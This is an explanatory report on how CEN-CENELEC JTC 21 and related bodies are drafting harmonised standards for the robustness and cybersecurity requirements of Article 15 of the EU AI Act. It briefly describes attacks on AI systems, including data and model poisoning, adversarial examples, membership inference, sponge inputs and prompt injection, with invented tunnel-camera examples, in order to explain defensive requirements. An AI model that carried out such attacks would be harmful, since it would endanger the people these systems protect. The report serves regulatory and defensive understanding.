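# European harmonised standards for AI robustness and cybersecurity: the work of CEN-CENELEC JTC 21

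## What the AI Act requires and how a standard can show compliance

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It regulates AI systems according to the harm they could do. The Act bans a few practices and places few or no duties on most systems. It sets binding design requirements for high-risk AI systems, which are identified by their use or product category. Examples include recruitment software, systems that help run critical infrastructure and some law-enforcement tools. The duties for high-risk systems fall mainly on the provider, the organisation that develops such a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name.

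The Act states these requirements in general terms, and European standards are to supply the technical detail. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are drafting those standards through a joint committee called JTC 21, at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission explained in a 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions, that EU product law has since 1985 set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards. These are European standards drafted at the Commission's request to support an EU law.

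### Article 15

Article 15(1) of the Act requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout its life cycle (European Commission, *Article 15*). The Act sets no numerical threshold for "appropriate". The provider must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", but does not mention cybersecurity. The requirements on providers do not apply yet. After a postponement in 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the category of system (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*).

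In paragraph 4, robustness means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, including those that arise when the system interacts with people or other systems. The system must be "as resilient as possible" to these problems, and providers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. In an invented example, an AI system uses cameras to monitor a road tunnel and closes the lane behind any stopped vehicle. An operator might enter the wrong lane number (an error), a camera might lose power (a fault), or the camera clock might run two minutes behind the control room's, so that alarms no longer match the pictures (an inconsistency). One way to make the system robust is redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, such as a second camera or signals that turn red whenever the picture disappears.

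Providers of systems that continue to learn after release must also eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs shape the data the system learns from next and can reinforce the bias. They must deal with any loops that remain. For example, a recruitment system that slightly favours graduates of one university will send more of them to interview. More of them get hired, the system learns from the new hires, and the bias grows.

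Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting the system's vulnerabilities. Some of these vulnerabilities can occur in any software. For example, an attacker with the tunnel operator's stolen password would not need to know anything about machine learning. A recital (an explanatory passage at the head of the Act) reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya mentions the underlying IT infrastructure as a point of attack, along with the training data and the trained model. Paragraph 5 also lists threats specific to AI, against which providers must take measures "where appropriate". The examples that follow are again invented.

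- Data poisoning corrupts the data from which a model learns. A contractor who labels footage for the tunnel system marks every white van as empty road, and the finished model ignores white vans.
- Model poisoning corrupts a pre-trained component. The provider builds on an image model from a public download site, and whoever uploaded it has trained it to miss any vehicle that carries a certain symbol.
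- An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often slightly, so that a model gives a wrong output. The Act's other name for this is model evasion. A patterned sticker on a vehicle may be enough.
- A confidentiality attack draws information out of a system. In membership inference, which the recital mentions, the attacker queries a model to find out whether a particular record was in its training data. If the model learned from the patients of one clinic, the answer gives away that a named person was a patient there.
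- Model flaws, the last item, have no definition in the paragraph. A plausible case is a recruitment model that gives top marks to any CV containing some odd string of characters, which an applicant discovers and uses.

Robustness and cybersecurity failures can look identical from a tunnel's control room. Suppose soot builds up on a camera lens and the model stops detecting dark cars, or someone attaches a printed pattern to the back of a van to make the model mistake it for empty road. In both cases, a vehicle can stop in the tunnel without triggering an alarm. The dirty lens falls under Article 15(4), which covers robustness, while the printed pattern falls under Article 15(5), which covers cybersecurity, because someone intended the system to fail.

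Intent also changes what a test can establish. A provider can measure how often the model misses a car at a given thickness of soot and expect roughly the same result in service. Test results are a less reliable guide to deliberate attacks, because an attacker looks for the model's weak spots and may try something the provider's testers never thought of. Machine-learning researchers call a model's resistance to adversarial examples "adversarial robustness", but the Act treats it as part of cybersecurity.

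*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house scientific service, says standards should set criteria for choosing robustness measures and metrics and specify the test conditions, but are not expected to prescribe how to measure robustness for every system. For cybersecurity, it calls for a security risk assessment and a mitigation plan, with specific security objectives that testing can verify. It says these objectives should apply mainly to the whole system, because defences inside a model or dataset cannot always be expected to work perfectly. In the tunnel example, that would mean judging whether a fooled camera leads to a collision, and the assessment could take into account a radar sensor beside the camera.

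### CEN, CENELEC and JTC 21

CEN is the European Committee for Standardization, and CENELEC is its counterpart for electrical engineering. The EU recognises them and ETSI, which covers telecommunications, as the three European standardisation organisations. The members of CEN and CENELEC are national standards bodies and committees (44 organisations, according to CEN-CENELEC), and these members vote on standards. Companies, ministries and consumer groups have no vote of their own and work through their national body, which is supposed to collect the views of interested parties in its country and cast a vote that reflects the balance among them.

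CEN and CENELEC set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) on 1 June 2021, about six weeks after the Commission proposed the AI Act. Under the CENELEC rules for joint committees, each country sends a single delegation for both organisations. In *Harmonised standards for the AI Act in the European and OECD context*, the committee's chair, Hallensleben (2025), put its size in May 2025 at about 200 experts, with more than 1,000 others active in the national committees behind them. CEN-CENELEC put it at more than 300 experts from over 20 countries in 2026. The committee has five working groups: a strategic advisory group and groups on operational aspects, engineering aspects, foundational and societal aspects, and cybersecurity.

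Whom these experts represent is disputed. Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group whose complaint led to the Ombudsman's inquiry, argued that a few large companies dominate the work. The Commission answered with a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. That figure deserves some caution because the Commission holds no official statistics on this, and the committee's membership list does not show the experts' employers.

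### From request to presumption of conformity

The procedure begins with a standardisation request, a European Commission decision that asks the standards organisations for standards on specified subjects by a set date. CEN and CENELEC can refuse such a request. For the AI Act, the Commission issued a request in 2023 and an amended version in 2025. It covers ten subjects, with robustness and cybersecurity listed separately.

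Experts in the working groups then draft the standard by consensus, which does not require unanimity. CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. Seven Commission officials attend as observers, according to the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman. They advise on the law and point out problems early, but they do not write the text or vote.

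Once the committee agrees on a draft, it goes out for enquiry as a prEN (draft European standard). The internal regulations of CEN-CENELEC (2026) allow twelve weeks for this stage, with a possible extension of four. National bodies both comment and vote during this period. People outside those bodies can also comment, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The committee must decide what to do with every comment it receives. If the vote fails, the committee can revise the draft and hold only one more enquiry.

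The last ballot, the formal vote, lasts eight weeks, and members can only approve, reject or abstain. At this point the rules permit only corrections of obvious editorial errors and, in exceptional cases, limited technical changes to prevent a deficient standard. The committee may skip the formal vote if the enquiry was positive and it accepted no technical changes. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a looser arrangement for the AI Act standards, under which comments can be left for the next version after a positive enquiry. A national body with serious objections therefore has good reason to vote no at the enquiry, and CEN advises voting yes only if the draft would be acceptable without the requested changes.

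CEN approves a standard if at least 55% of the votes cast are in favour and the countries in favour hold at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. CENELEC requires a simple majority of votes and 71% of the weighted votes. Neither counts abstentions. Under CEN's *Voting policy*, votes on standards requested by the Commission are also counted twice, because membership extends beyond the EU and includes the British body, BSI. The first count includes all members, and the second includes only the "Blue-type" members, broadly the bodies from the EU and the European Economic Area. If the Blue-type members approve the standard, it passes even if the full membership has rejected it. If only the full membership approves it, it goes to further discussion, and the Blue-type members decide if there is no consensus.

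CEN and CENELEC then publish the standard, now with the prefix EN. National bodies must adopt it unchanged, normally within six months, and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. At this point the standard is on sale, but it has no special effect under the AI Act.

That effect depends on the Commission, which checks the standard against both the request and the law. For the AI Act, it chose to do this with its own staff, using a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Several criteria bear directly on Article 15. The text should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and compliance should be objectively verifiable. The assessor also needs Annex ZA, a table at the back of a harmonised standard that shows which legal requirements each clause is meant to satisfy. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*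 (2026), the decision that closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026, described the Commission's review as meaningful and substantive. It found no maladministration but urged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

If the assessment is favourable, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Article 40 of the Act applies only once this reference is published. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, authorities must then presume that a high-risk system which conforms to the standard, or to parts of it, meets the Act's requirements "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". In practice, this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to an authority that doubts the system, which has to show that it falls short. The presumption is limited to the coverage set out in Annex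 ZA, so a standard that dealt with data poisoning but left out adversarial examples would give a provider no presumption of conformity for attacks such as the sticker on the van.

EN 18286, the first AI Act standard to complete this process, shows how easily publication is confused with citation. It sets out a quality management system for providers, the subject of Article 17, and CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. On 23 July BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) advertised the British edition as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act", which was premature. The Commission's decision citing the standard took effect only on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Until then, even a provider who followed EN 18286 in full had no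 presumption of conformity. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), published a week after BSI's announcement, correctly called it the first harmonised standard for the Act, since a standard is harmonised by virtue of the Commission's request.

Even a cited standard is voluntary. A provider may meet the Act's requirements in another way, but must then assemble its own evidence and persuade the assessor or authority that it is sufficient. This could take a long time under a provision as general as Article 15, which is why companies are so eager to have the standards. If a member state or the European Parliament objects that a cited standard does not fully satisfy the requirements it is meant to cover, the Commission may keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

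## The Commission's requests to the standards bodies, 2022 to 2025

The Commission started asking for AI standards more than two years before the AI Act became law. It issued a first draft request on 20 May 2022, according to CEN-CENELEC's *ETUC’s position on the draft standardization request*. It hoped to have harmonised standards ready when the Act began to apply, which it then expected around the turn of 2025. The draft went to all three European standardisation organisations. Frost (2022) wrote on ETSI's website, in *Standardization request in support of safe & trustworthy artificial intelligence*, that ETSI had joined CEN and CENELEC in confirming that the work fell within its competence. By December the Commission was addressing only CEN and CENELEC, and told them to consult ETSI.

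The December version, the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (2022), listed ten subjects, and the list has survived every later rewrite:

1. risk management
2. governance and quality of datasets
3. record keeping through logging
4. transparency and information for users
5. human oversight
6. accuracy
7. robustness
8. cybersecurity
9. quality management for providers
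10. conformity assessment

In the draft, the Commission asked for "European standards" or "European standardisation deliverables" on each subject, the latter being a term for other technical specifications that the standards bodies adopt. It could not ask for harmonised standards because the AI Act was still a proposal in 2022, and *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), the general EU law on standardisation, requires a harmonised standard to serve the application of an EU law. Standards written on this basis could not have given anyone a presumption of conformity. The Commission noted in the draft that it might amend the request once the Act was final.

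The Commission adopted the request on 22 May 2023 as Decision C(2023)3215, also known by its mandate number, M/593. CEN and CENELEC accepted it. Under a 2022 amendment to the standardisation regulation, only representatives of the national standards bodies may decide whether to accept a request, and they have one month to do so. The Commission had meanwhile moved the deadline from 31 January to 30 April 2025, which allowed just under two years for the work. CMS's *Igniting the Path to Trustworthy AI*, a law-firm commentary from the time, observed that most standards take three to four years.

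In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC reported "significant delays". The Commission responded on 14 January 2025 with its *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025), which would have kept the 2023 decision in force but rewritten large parts of it. By June the Commission had decided that the changes were too extensive for an amendment. Its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), numbered C(2025)3871 or M/613, repealed and replaced the 2023 decision (M/593), although CEN-CENELEC still described M/613 as an amendment to M/593 in October 2025.

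| Version | Date | Standards due | Request expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft request | 5 December 2022 | 31 January 2025 | 30 November 2025 |
| C(2023)3215 (M/593) | 22 May 2023 | 30 April 2025 | 28 February 2026 |
| Draft amendment | 14 January 2025 | 31 August 2025 | 28 February 2027 |
| C(2025)3871 (M/613) | 23 June 2025 | 31 August 2025 | 28 February 2027 |

The June decision asks for harmonised standards, which opens the way to a presumption of conformity.

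### How the wording on robustness and cybersecurity changed

The Commission had to describe robustness and cybersecurity itself in the early versions because there was no final law to cite. Its 2022 draft asked for robustness specifications that considered "relevant sources of errors, faults and inconsistencies" and the system's interactions with its environment. It also mentioned systems that keep learning after release, and their feedback loops. The CMS summary of the 2023 decision describes similar requirements.

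The cybersecurity paragraph called for organisational and technical solutions to make AI systems resilient against "malicious third parties" who try to alter a system's use, behaviour or performance, or to compromise its security properties. Where appropriate, these solutions had to include measures against attacks on training data (such as data poisoning), on trained models (such as "adversarial attacks") and on the underlying IT infrastructure. StandICT.eu's *Cybersecurity for AI Systems* gives a version of this passage with "adversarial examples" in place of "adversarial attacks". "Adversarial examples" is the narrower term because it doesn't cover other attacks on trained models, such as model theft.

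The new Annex II of 2025 omits all of this description. Its section 2.7 requires specifications for robustness that "comprehensively cover all elements referred to in Article 15(4)" of the Act. Section 2.8 uses the same wording for cybersecurity and Article 15(5). The January draft already contained both sentences in nearly the same words.

The cross-reference changes what the committee has to deliver. Article 15(5) names model poisoning, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, none of which the 2022 draft named. The draft's list consisted of examples, so a committee could have added these attacks, and a confidentiality attack arguably "compromises security properties". But a committee could also have defended leaving them out. Under the 2025 text it has to address each one, subject to the Act's qualifier that providers take such measures "where appropriate". The text also now refers to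 an "unauthorised" third party instead of a "malicious" one, which would cover a hobbyist who puts a pattern on his van to see how a tunnel camera responds, even if he means no harm. On robustness, the committee must now follow the Act's requirement that systems be "as resilient as possible", whereas the draft required only that specifications take the sources of error into consideration.

The request still refers to the IT infrastructure indirectly, because Annex II requires CEN and CENELEC to take the Act's recitals fully into consideration, and the recital on cybersecurity mentions that infrastructure.

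"Comprehensively" applies to the standards in an area taken together. Annex II allows a single standard to cover only part of a requirement, provided that the standard's Annex ZA (called "Annex Z" in the decision) identifies what is missing. CEN and CENELEC could therefore publish a cybersecurity standard that does not address confidentiality attacks, but the request would remain unfulfilled until another document covered them.

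Section 2.8 also requires the standards to take "due account" of the essential requirements in Annex I of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's 2024 law on the security of products with digital elements, which include most software and connected devices. In 2022 the Commission had to refer to the proposal for that law, which was then three months old. "Due account" is a looser obligation than comprehensive coverage, but the decision does not specify how much looser. The purpose is to spare providers from having to satisfy two conflicting sets of rules on problems that any networked product can have, such as the stolen operator's password in the tunnel example.

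### Three subjects that must fit together

The Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in one article, but the request lists them on three separate lines. The European Commission therefore requires CEN and CENELEC to ensure "coherence" among the three, so that together they meet the general duty in Article 15(1). For example, if the provider of the tunnel system adds a filter that discards suspicious-looking images, the filter may defeat the printed pattern on the van but also discard images of vans that are merely dirty, which lowers accuracy. With separate standards for the three properties, each part of such a system could meet its own standard without anyone noticing the trade-off.

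The request is much more specific about accuracy than about robustness or cybersecurity. Section 2.6 requires standards under which providers "select, declare, and reliably measure and validate" accuracy metrics and levels. Where justified, the standards must also establish metrics and tools for particular kinds of system. The 2022 draft referred only to "allowing" providers to declare their metrics. The request defines accuracy as the capability of a system to perform the task for which it was designed, to distinguish it from the narrower statistical measure. Writing for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, Shrishak (2023) welcomed the inclusion of that definition in the 2023 decision in *ICCL recommendations in European Commission’s AI standardisation request*. His example was cancer diagnosis, where a system can score well on statistical accuracy and still miss a dangerous number of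 tumours.

Sections 2.7 and 2.8 mention no metrics, levels or measurement tools, so the only guidance on how testable the robustness and cybersecurity standards must be is in the general conditions in Annex II.

### Conditions that bear on testing

The main condition requires harmonised standards to include methods for verification, validation and testing, "objectively verifiable criteria", and workable methods for assessing compliance. It begins with the qualifier "where applicable". The 2022 draft had a similar qualifier, "to the necessary extent".

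A clause requiring the tunnel system to "withstand adversarial examples" would fail this condition, because two competent testers could examine the same system and disagree. A clause requiring it to detect 95% of stopped vehicles in a fixed set of altered images would pass. A clause requiring the provider to list plausible attacks, test against each and keep the records would probably pass too, since an assessor can check whether the records exist. Annex II permits "technology-based, process-based or methodology-based" specifications on equal terms. A committee can therefore satisfy the words "objectively verifiable" with requirements on what the provider does, even though meeting them may show little about how the finished model behaves under attack. A later section discusses whether a committee could do better for deliberate attacks.

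In a recital to the January 2025 draft, the Commission wrote that detailed specifications for high-risk AI, "such as appropriate test methods or equivalent verifiable and reproducible approaches", were being developed for the first time on the basis of product safety law. It singled out risks to fundamental rights as particularly difficult. In the June decision, it shortened this to a remark that the matters are "technically complex and novel".

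Since no standard can foresee every use of an AI system, the European Commission requires the standards to cover at least "a range of technical solutions and options", which the provider assesses in light of the system's intended purpose. This provision moved from a footnote with the verb "should" in 2022 to the main text with "shall" in 2025. Two providers of similar systems may therefore choose different defences and both conform. That flexibility is sensible for a standard that has to serve both recruitment software and tunnels, but it is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own assessment checklist, under which a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices. Guidance on how to choose among the options would help, but the Commission's decision qualifies its request for such guidance with "possibly". The committee may also write specifications for particular sectors, or for biometric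 systems, where the general ones are not detailed enough.

The standards must also take into account the state of the art, which Annex II defines as a developed stage of technical capability at a given time, based on consolidated findings and accepted as good practice. This "does not necessarily imply the latest scientific research still in an experimental stage", or technology that is not yet mature. The committee therefore need not require a defence against adversarial examples that exists only in research papers. It must still cover the attack, because section 2.8 requires the standards to address every element of Article 15(5). If no mature defence exists, the committee has to require something else, such as a limit on what the system may do when an attack on its model succeeds.

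Other conditions keep a standard from appearing to cover more than it does. Its structure must separate the clauses that a provider needs for compliance with the Act from those that are extra. Drafters may not present a clause that merely refers to another standard as covering the legal requirements dealt with there. For example, a line that only points to an outside document on data poisoning would not help a provider show compliance. Drafters should also avoid chains in which one standard refers to a second, which refers to a third.

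### The limits on using international standards

That rule most affects the adoption of international standards, which is the obvious shortcut. ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and the IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) also write AI standards, and long-standing agreements allow CEN and CENELEC to adopt their texts. In the 2022 draft, the Commission expected some of this, on condition that CEN and CENELEC adapted the texts to EU law. CMS understood in 2023 that the plan was to use existing and forthcoming ISO standards "as much as possible", and doubted that the deadline was achievable otherwise.

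By 2025 the Commission had become warier of relying on ISO and IEC texts. Recital 16 of the June decision still allows harmonised standards to be based wholly or partly on them, but adds that they should not be unless compatibility with the "purpose and approach" of the AI Act "can be ensured". Compatibility means consistency with the Act's definitions, objectives, requirements and obligations, and with the EU's values. The January draft had listed the same points as conditions, but without the words "should not".

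An international standard can cover the same topic as the Act but have a different aim. If a standard told companies to rank security risks by the damage they could do to the business, the tunnel operator might reasonably put the theft of its software at the top and a missed van near the bottom. The Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, so that ranking would be wrong for its purposes even if the operator had followed the standard correctly.

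Annex II allows a harmonised standard to require the use of another standard with a different focus or different objectives, but its foreword and Annex ZA must point out the differences. Annex ZA must also state that users should interpret the provisions in the light of the Act's purpose, scope and approach. Drafters should build on international terms as far as possible, but no definition may contradict one in the Act, and where two definitions differ without contradiction, the Act's prevails. Pointing out different objectives in an annex is a weak remedy because the provider must still work out what to do differently. The committee therefore has good reason to rewrite the requirements themselves, although this takes longer than adopting them unchanged.

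The European Commission holds a European standards body that accepts one of its requests fully accountable for the result, even when that body develops the standard with ISO or IEC. The Commission sets this out in its handbook on these requests, the *Vademecum on European Standardisation in support of Union Legislation and policies* (2015).

### What the dates bind

The deadline of 31 August 2025 fell ten weeks after the Commission adopted the decision, although the enquiry alone normally takes twelve weeks. CEN and CENELEC had already told Euronews (2025) in April that the work would run into 2026, and the committee's secretariat expected the first mature drafts to reach public consultation only in the last quarter of 2025. The rest of the timetable was no more realistic. CEN and CENELEC had two months from notification to submit an updated work programme, so a programme submitted on the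 last day allowed would have arrived about a week before the standards were due. They also had to report every three months, so the first regular report would have come after the deadline.

The most likely explanation is that the Commission copied the date from the January draft, when the deadline was still seven and a half months away. The secretariat's slides, circulated in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), give the new deadline as August 2026, when the high-risk requirements were then due to apply, but the decision itself clearly gives the year as 2025.

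When CEN and CENELEC accept a request, they commit to meeting its deadline. The European Commission says in the handbook that a request is more than an invitation, but that the standardisation regulation provides no specific sanctions for lateness. The Commission may instead reduce EU funding or agree a new date, and where a law allows it, other technical specifications may replace the missing standard. A late standard remains eligible for citation, because citation under the regulation depends on whether the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover.

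The deadline also does not oblige the Commission to cite a standard by any particular day, and it does not affect when providers must comply with Article 15. The Act sets those compliance dates, and only the legislature can change them.

The expiry date has more force. The decision lapses on 28 February 2027, nine months before the requirements start to apply to the first group of high-risk systems. According to the handbook, requests do not normally expire automatically when the work is complete, because committees need them as terms of reference when they revise a standard. Once a request expires, it no longer covers revisions, and the Commission cannot cite a standard as harmonised unless a request covers it. For example, if CEN and CENELEC adopted the cybersecurity standard in April 2027, the Commission would probably have to extend or replace the request before it could cite the standard.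 The Commission postponed the expiry date by a year in 2025 and could do so again, but it would first need the opinion of a committee of member states.

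## How the committees divided the security work, 2021 to 2026

The Commission's requests settled which organisations were responsible for the AI Act standards, but not which of their committees would write about security. Several had a reasonable claim, because the work needs expertise in both machine learning and security. Fooling a tunnel camera with a printed pattern, for example, exploits the way a model learns to recognise vehicles, which machine-learning experts understand best. But an attacker who corrupts the training footage may have reached it with a stolen password, a familiar problem for security experts.

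### The groups and their remits

Within the joint committee of ISO and the IEC on information technology, subcommittee SC 27 writes standards on information security and SC 42 writes standards on AI. CEN and CENELEC have a similar pair, Joint Technical Committee 13 (JTC 13) on cybersecurity and data protection and JTC 21 on AI. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), a study for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, reported that JTC 13 mainly turns international standards into European ones, especially those of SC 27, and writes its own where EU law needs something that does not yet exist. The study described a similar relationship between JTC 21 and SC 42. The Vienna Agreement between ISO and CEN and the Frankfurt Agreement between the IEC and CENELEC make these arrangements possible.

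JTC 13's handling of ISO/IEC 27000, which defines the basic vocabulary of information security, is typical. SC 27 revised the standard, and in February 2026 JTC 13 sent the text of ISO/IEC (2025) to CEN and CENELEC's management centre to prepare for a formal vote.

ETSI began working on AI security before JTC 21 existed. In 2019 it set up an industry specification group called Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI), which wrote reports on the problem before anyone tried to write requirements, including a classification of threats, a survey of defences and a study of how hardware affects AI security. A full technical committee, TC SAI, took over the work in December 2023. In *A view from ETSI TC SAI* (2025), the committee's chair, Cadzow, counted 16 publications by May 2025. He also co-wrote the ENISA study with two others.

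JTC 21 has assigned AI cybersecurity to its Working Group 5. According to iTeh Standards' *Joint standardization on Cybersecurity for AI systems*, the group is to explore what AI systems specifically need from cybersecurity standards and to develop those standards. In May 2025, Hallensleben, who chairs JTC 21, described its work as a collaboration with ETSI, ENISA and JTC 13.

The original plan did not include a separate standard on AI cybersecurity. The ENISA study listed JTC 21's projects as of early 2023, and only one new European document was to address cybersecurity. This was a broad document on "AI trustworthiness characterisation" that was also to cover accuracy, robustness, transparency and human oversight. By September 2025, slides from the committee's secretariat, circulated by the Council of the EU, listed cybersecurity as one of five foundational standards.

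| Group | Remit | Main document for this work | Legal effect under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21, Working Group 5 | Security needs specific to AI systems | prEN 18282, a draft | None yet; presumption of conformity if the Commission cites the finished standard |
| JTC 13 | Cybersecurity and data protection | European editions of the ISO/IEC 27000 series | None |
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | AI | ISO/IEC 22989, on AI terms and concepts | None |
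| ISO/IEC SC 27 | Information security | ISO/IEC 27090, guidance on threats to AI systems | None |
| ETSI TC SAI | Security of AI | EN 304 223, baseline requirements | None |

An international standard could gain legal effect only if CEN and CENELEC adopted its text in response to the Commission's request and the Commission then cited the adopted standard.

### What ENISA found in 2023

Bezombes and colleagues reasoned that because AI is essentially software, standards for securing software should apply to it if someone explains how. They sorted attacks on AI under the three traditional aims of information security. Attacks on confidentiality extract the model or its training data. Poisoning and adversarial examples damage integrity. Attacks on availability stop the system from working, for instance with a "sponge example", an input designed to make the model compute for an unusually long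 time. In the tunnel, such an image could delay the alarm until after a collision. Article 15(5) does not name this attack, but its general duty to resist attempts to alter a system's performance arguably covers it.

Bezombes and colleagues identified three existing standards as particularly useful and concluded that they could "partially mitigate" the risks. ISO/IEC 27001 covers how an organisation manages information security, and ISO/IEC 27002 lists security controls. ISO 9001, on quality management, helps mainly with data quality. A tunnel provider that followed all three would restrict who can edit the training labels and would check samples of its contractors' work. Either measure might catch the contractor who marks white vans as empty road.

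One reason for "partially" is that ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO 9001 apply to organisations. A certificate is evidence that the provider manages its security sensibly, but not that the tunnel model can withstand a particular attack. Whether a model can withstand an attack depends on the system and where it operates, so the study called for an analysis of each system and, where necessary, standards for particular sectors.

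Traceability was another gap. Training data may come from many sources and go through several rounds of processing, and providers often build on other people's components. Several standards and drafts dealt with tracing data and components, but the study found the problem largely unaddressed in practice. If the tunnel provider discovers that one supplier's footage was poisoned, it needs to know which model versions were trained on it.

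The study also found that existing standards did not fully reflect how machine learning behaves, especially in their metrics and test procedures. A model accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, and a small change to an input can greatly change the output. Much of the work on adversarial examples, on measuring adversarial robustness and on data poisoning was still active research. Results were often not comparable, so it was not always clear which defences worked under which conditions. Bezombes and colleagues warned that this might leave gaps in the standards for Article 15, depending on how assessors would check compliance. They also found no adequate standard for the assessors' competence.

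Systems that keep learning after release were a particularly hard case. An attacker can poison them during operation, and checking the quality of incoming data in real time is very difficult. The provider would have to validate the data, monitor the system and reassess its risks continuously. According to the study, this was possible in principle but still a matter for research.

These findings date from March 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal and ISO/IEC 27090 was at a preparatory stage. They show what the committees had to work with at the start but are a poor guide to what exists now.

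### One committee or two

The ENISA study distinguished a narrow sense of cybersecurity, the protection of confidentiality, integrity and availability, from a broad one that adds properties such as robustness, accuracy, data quality and oversight. JTC 13 worked on the narrow sense and JTC 21 on the broad one. The study warned that this division could produce two sets of standards for the same property, one from security experts and one from AI experts, which it called "inefficient and even counterproductive".

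Adversarial examples show how that could happen. An AI committee treats them as a weakness in a model's performance, and SC 42 has a series on assessing the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029. A security committee treats them as an attack called evasion. If the two committees assumed different attackers, a tunnel provider's model could pass one committee's test and fail the other's. Findings made under one document also have to be applied under the others. For example, a new kind of printed pattern discovered in a security assessment should lead to changes in the provider's ordinary tests and in what the tunnel operators look out for. Some requirements may even conflict, since explaining a model in detail for transparency also helps attackers.

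There are good reasons to keep separate security committees. SC 27 and JTC 13 already have standards for passwords, access rights and incident response, and most of that advice applies unchanged to AI systems. An AI committee that rewrote it would take longer and might do it worse. The European Commission's request also supports this separation, because it requires the AI Act standards to focus primarily on the specific hazards of high-risk AI systems.

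Bezombes and colleagues recommended formal liaisons between security and AI committees, a shared vocabulary and a clear statement of who does what, but did not propose a merger. They also "strongly discouraged" the European organisations from "negative competition". Working Group 5 is close to what they had in mind, since it is part of the AI committee and works with the security bodies.

This arrangement makes competing treatments of AI-specific attacks less likely, but the working group's draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), covers only AI-specific cybersecurity and leaves conventional security to other standards. It covers the contractor's mislabelled vans but not the stolen password that let an intruder into the labelling tool, though a real attack could easily use both. The provider therefore still has to combine two sets of standards, and only the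 AI-specific set is being written to give a presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

### ISO/IEC 27090

The closest international counterpart to the working group's draft is ISO/IEC 27090, *Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems*. SC 27 started work on it in 2022, and ISO/IEC published it on 14 October 2026. It is for organisations of any type or size that develop or use AI systems.

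ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance, so it offers information and advice but sets no requirements. The public draft was titled *Guidance for addressing security threats to artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC, 2025). SC 27 dropped "Guidance for" from the final title, but ISO's abstract, as reproduced on a consultant's website (ISO27001security, *ISO/IEC 27090*), still describes the document as guidance.

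According to ISO27001security, the standard covers at least a dozen threats, including data and model poisoning, evasion, membership inference, model theft, and prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into the text that a model processes. It takes about a page for each threat to explain what it is, what damage it could do, and how to detect and mitigate it. An annex shows which stage of a system's life and which assets each attack affects.

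Almost all of this is relevant to Article 15(5), and the focus on deliberate attacks matches the Act's division between cybersecurity and robustness. But the standard is written from the point of view of the system's owner, as ISO27001security notes, whereas the Act is meant to protect people such as the drivers in the tunnel. The standard also gives only advice, which leaves an assessor without much to check. A provider that reads the page on evasion and does nothing has not breached any requirement. JTC 21 could borrow the list of threats and the vocabulary, but it had to write the requirements itself. The Joint Research Centre's *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* similarly concluded that the international standards JTC 21 was considering covered the Act's requirements only in part, and the committee already planned European standards for many of the gaps.

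### EN 304 223

ETSI did write requirements, adopting EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025 and publishing it the same month as *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The text began with the British government, which led an international consultation on secure AI and turned the results into a voluntary code of practice. ETSI used this work for a technical specification, TS 104 223, which it published in April 2025. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* also names guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies as a source. One sentence in the European standard still refers to what "the voluntary Code" expects of developers.

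The ETSI standard covers AI models and systems, including those that use deep neural networks, such as generative AI. It isn't limited to high-risk systems, but it excludes systems that academics build only for research and will never deploy. ETSI assigns duties mainly to three groups: developers, the operators who deploy and maintain a system, and "data custodians", who control data access and integrity. ETSI groups the 13 principles by five phases of a system's life.

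| Phase | Principles | Examples of what the standard requires |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1 to 4 | Train staff in AI security; analyse threats and manage the risks |
| Secure development | 5 to 9 | Keep an inventory of assets; record where public training data came from; test before release |
| Secure deployment | 10 | Tell users how the system uses their data and how it might fail |
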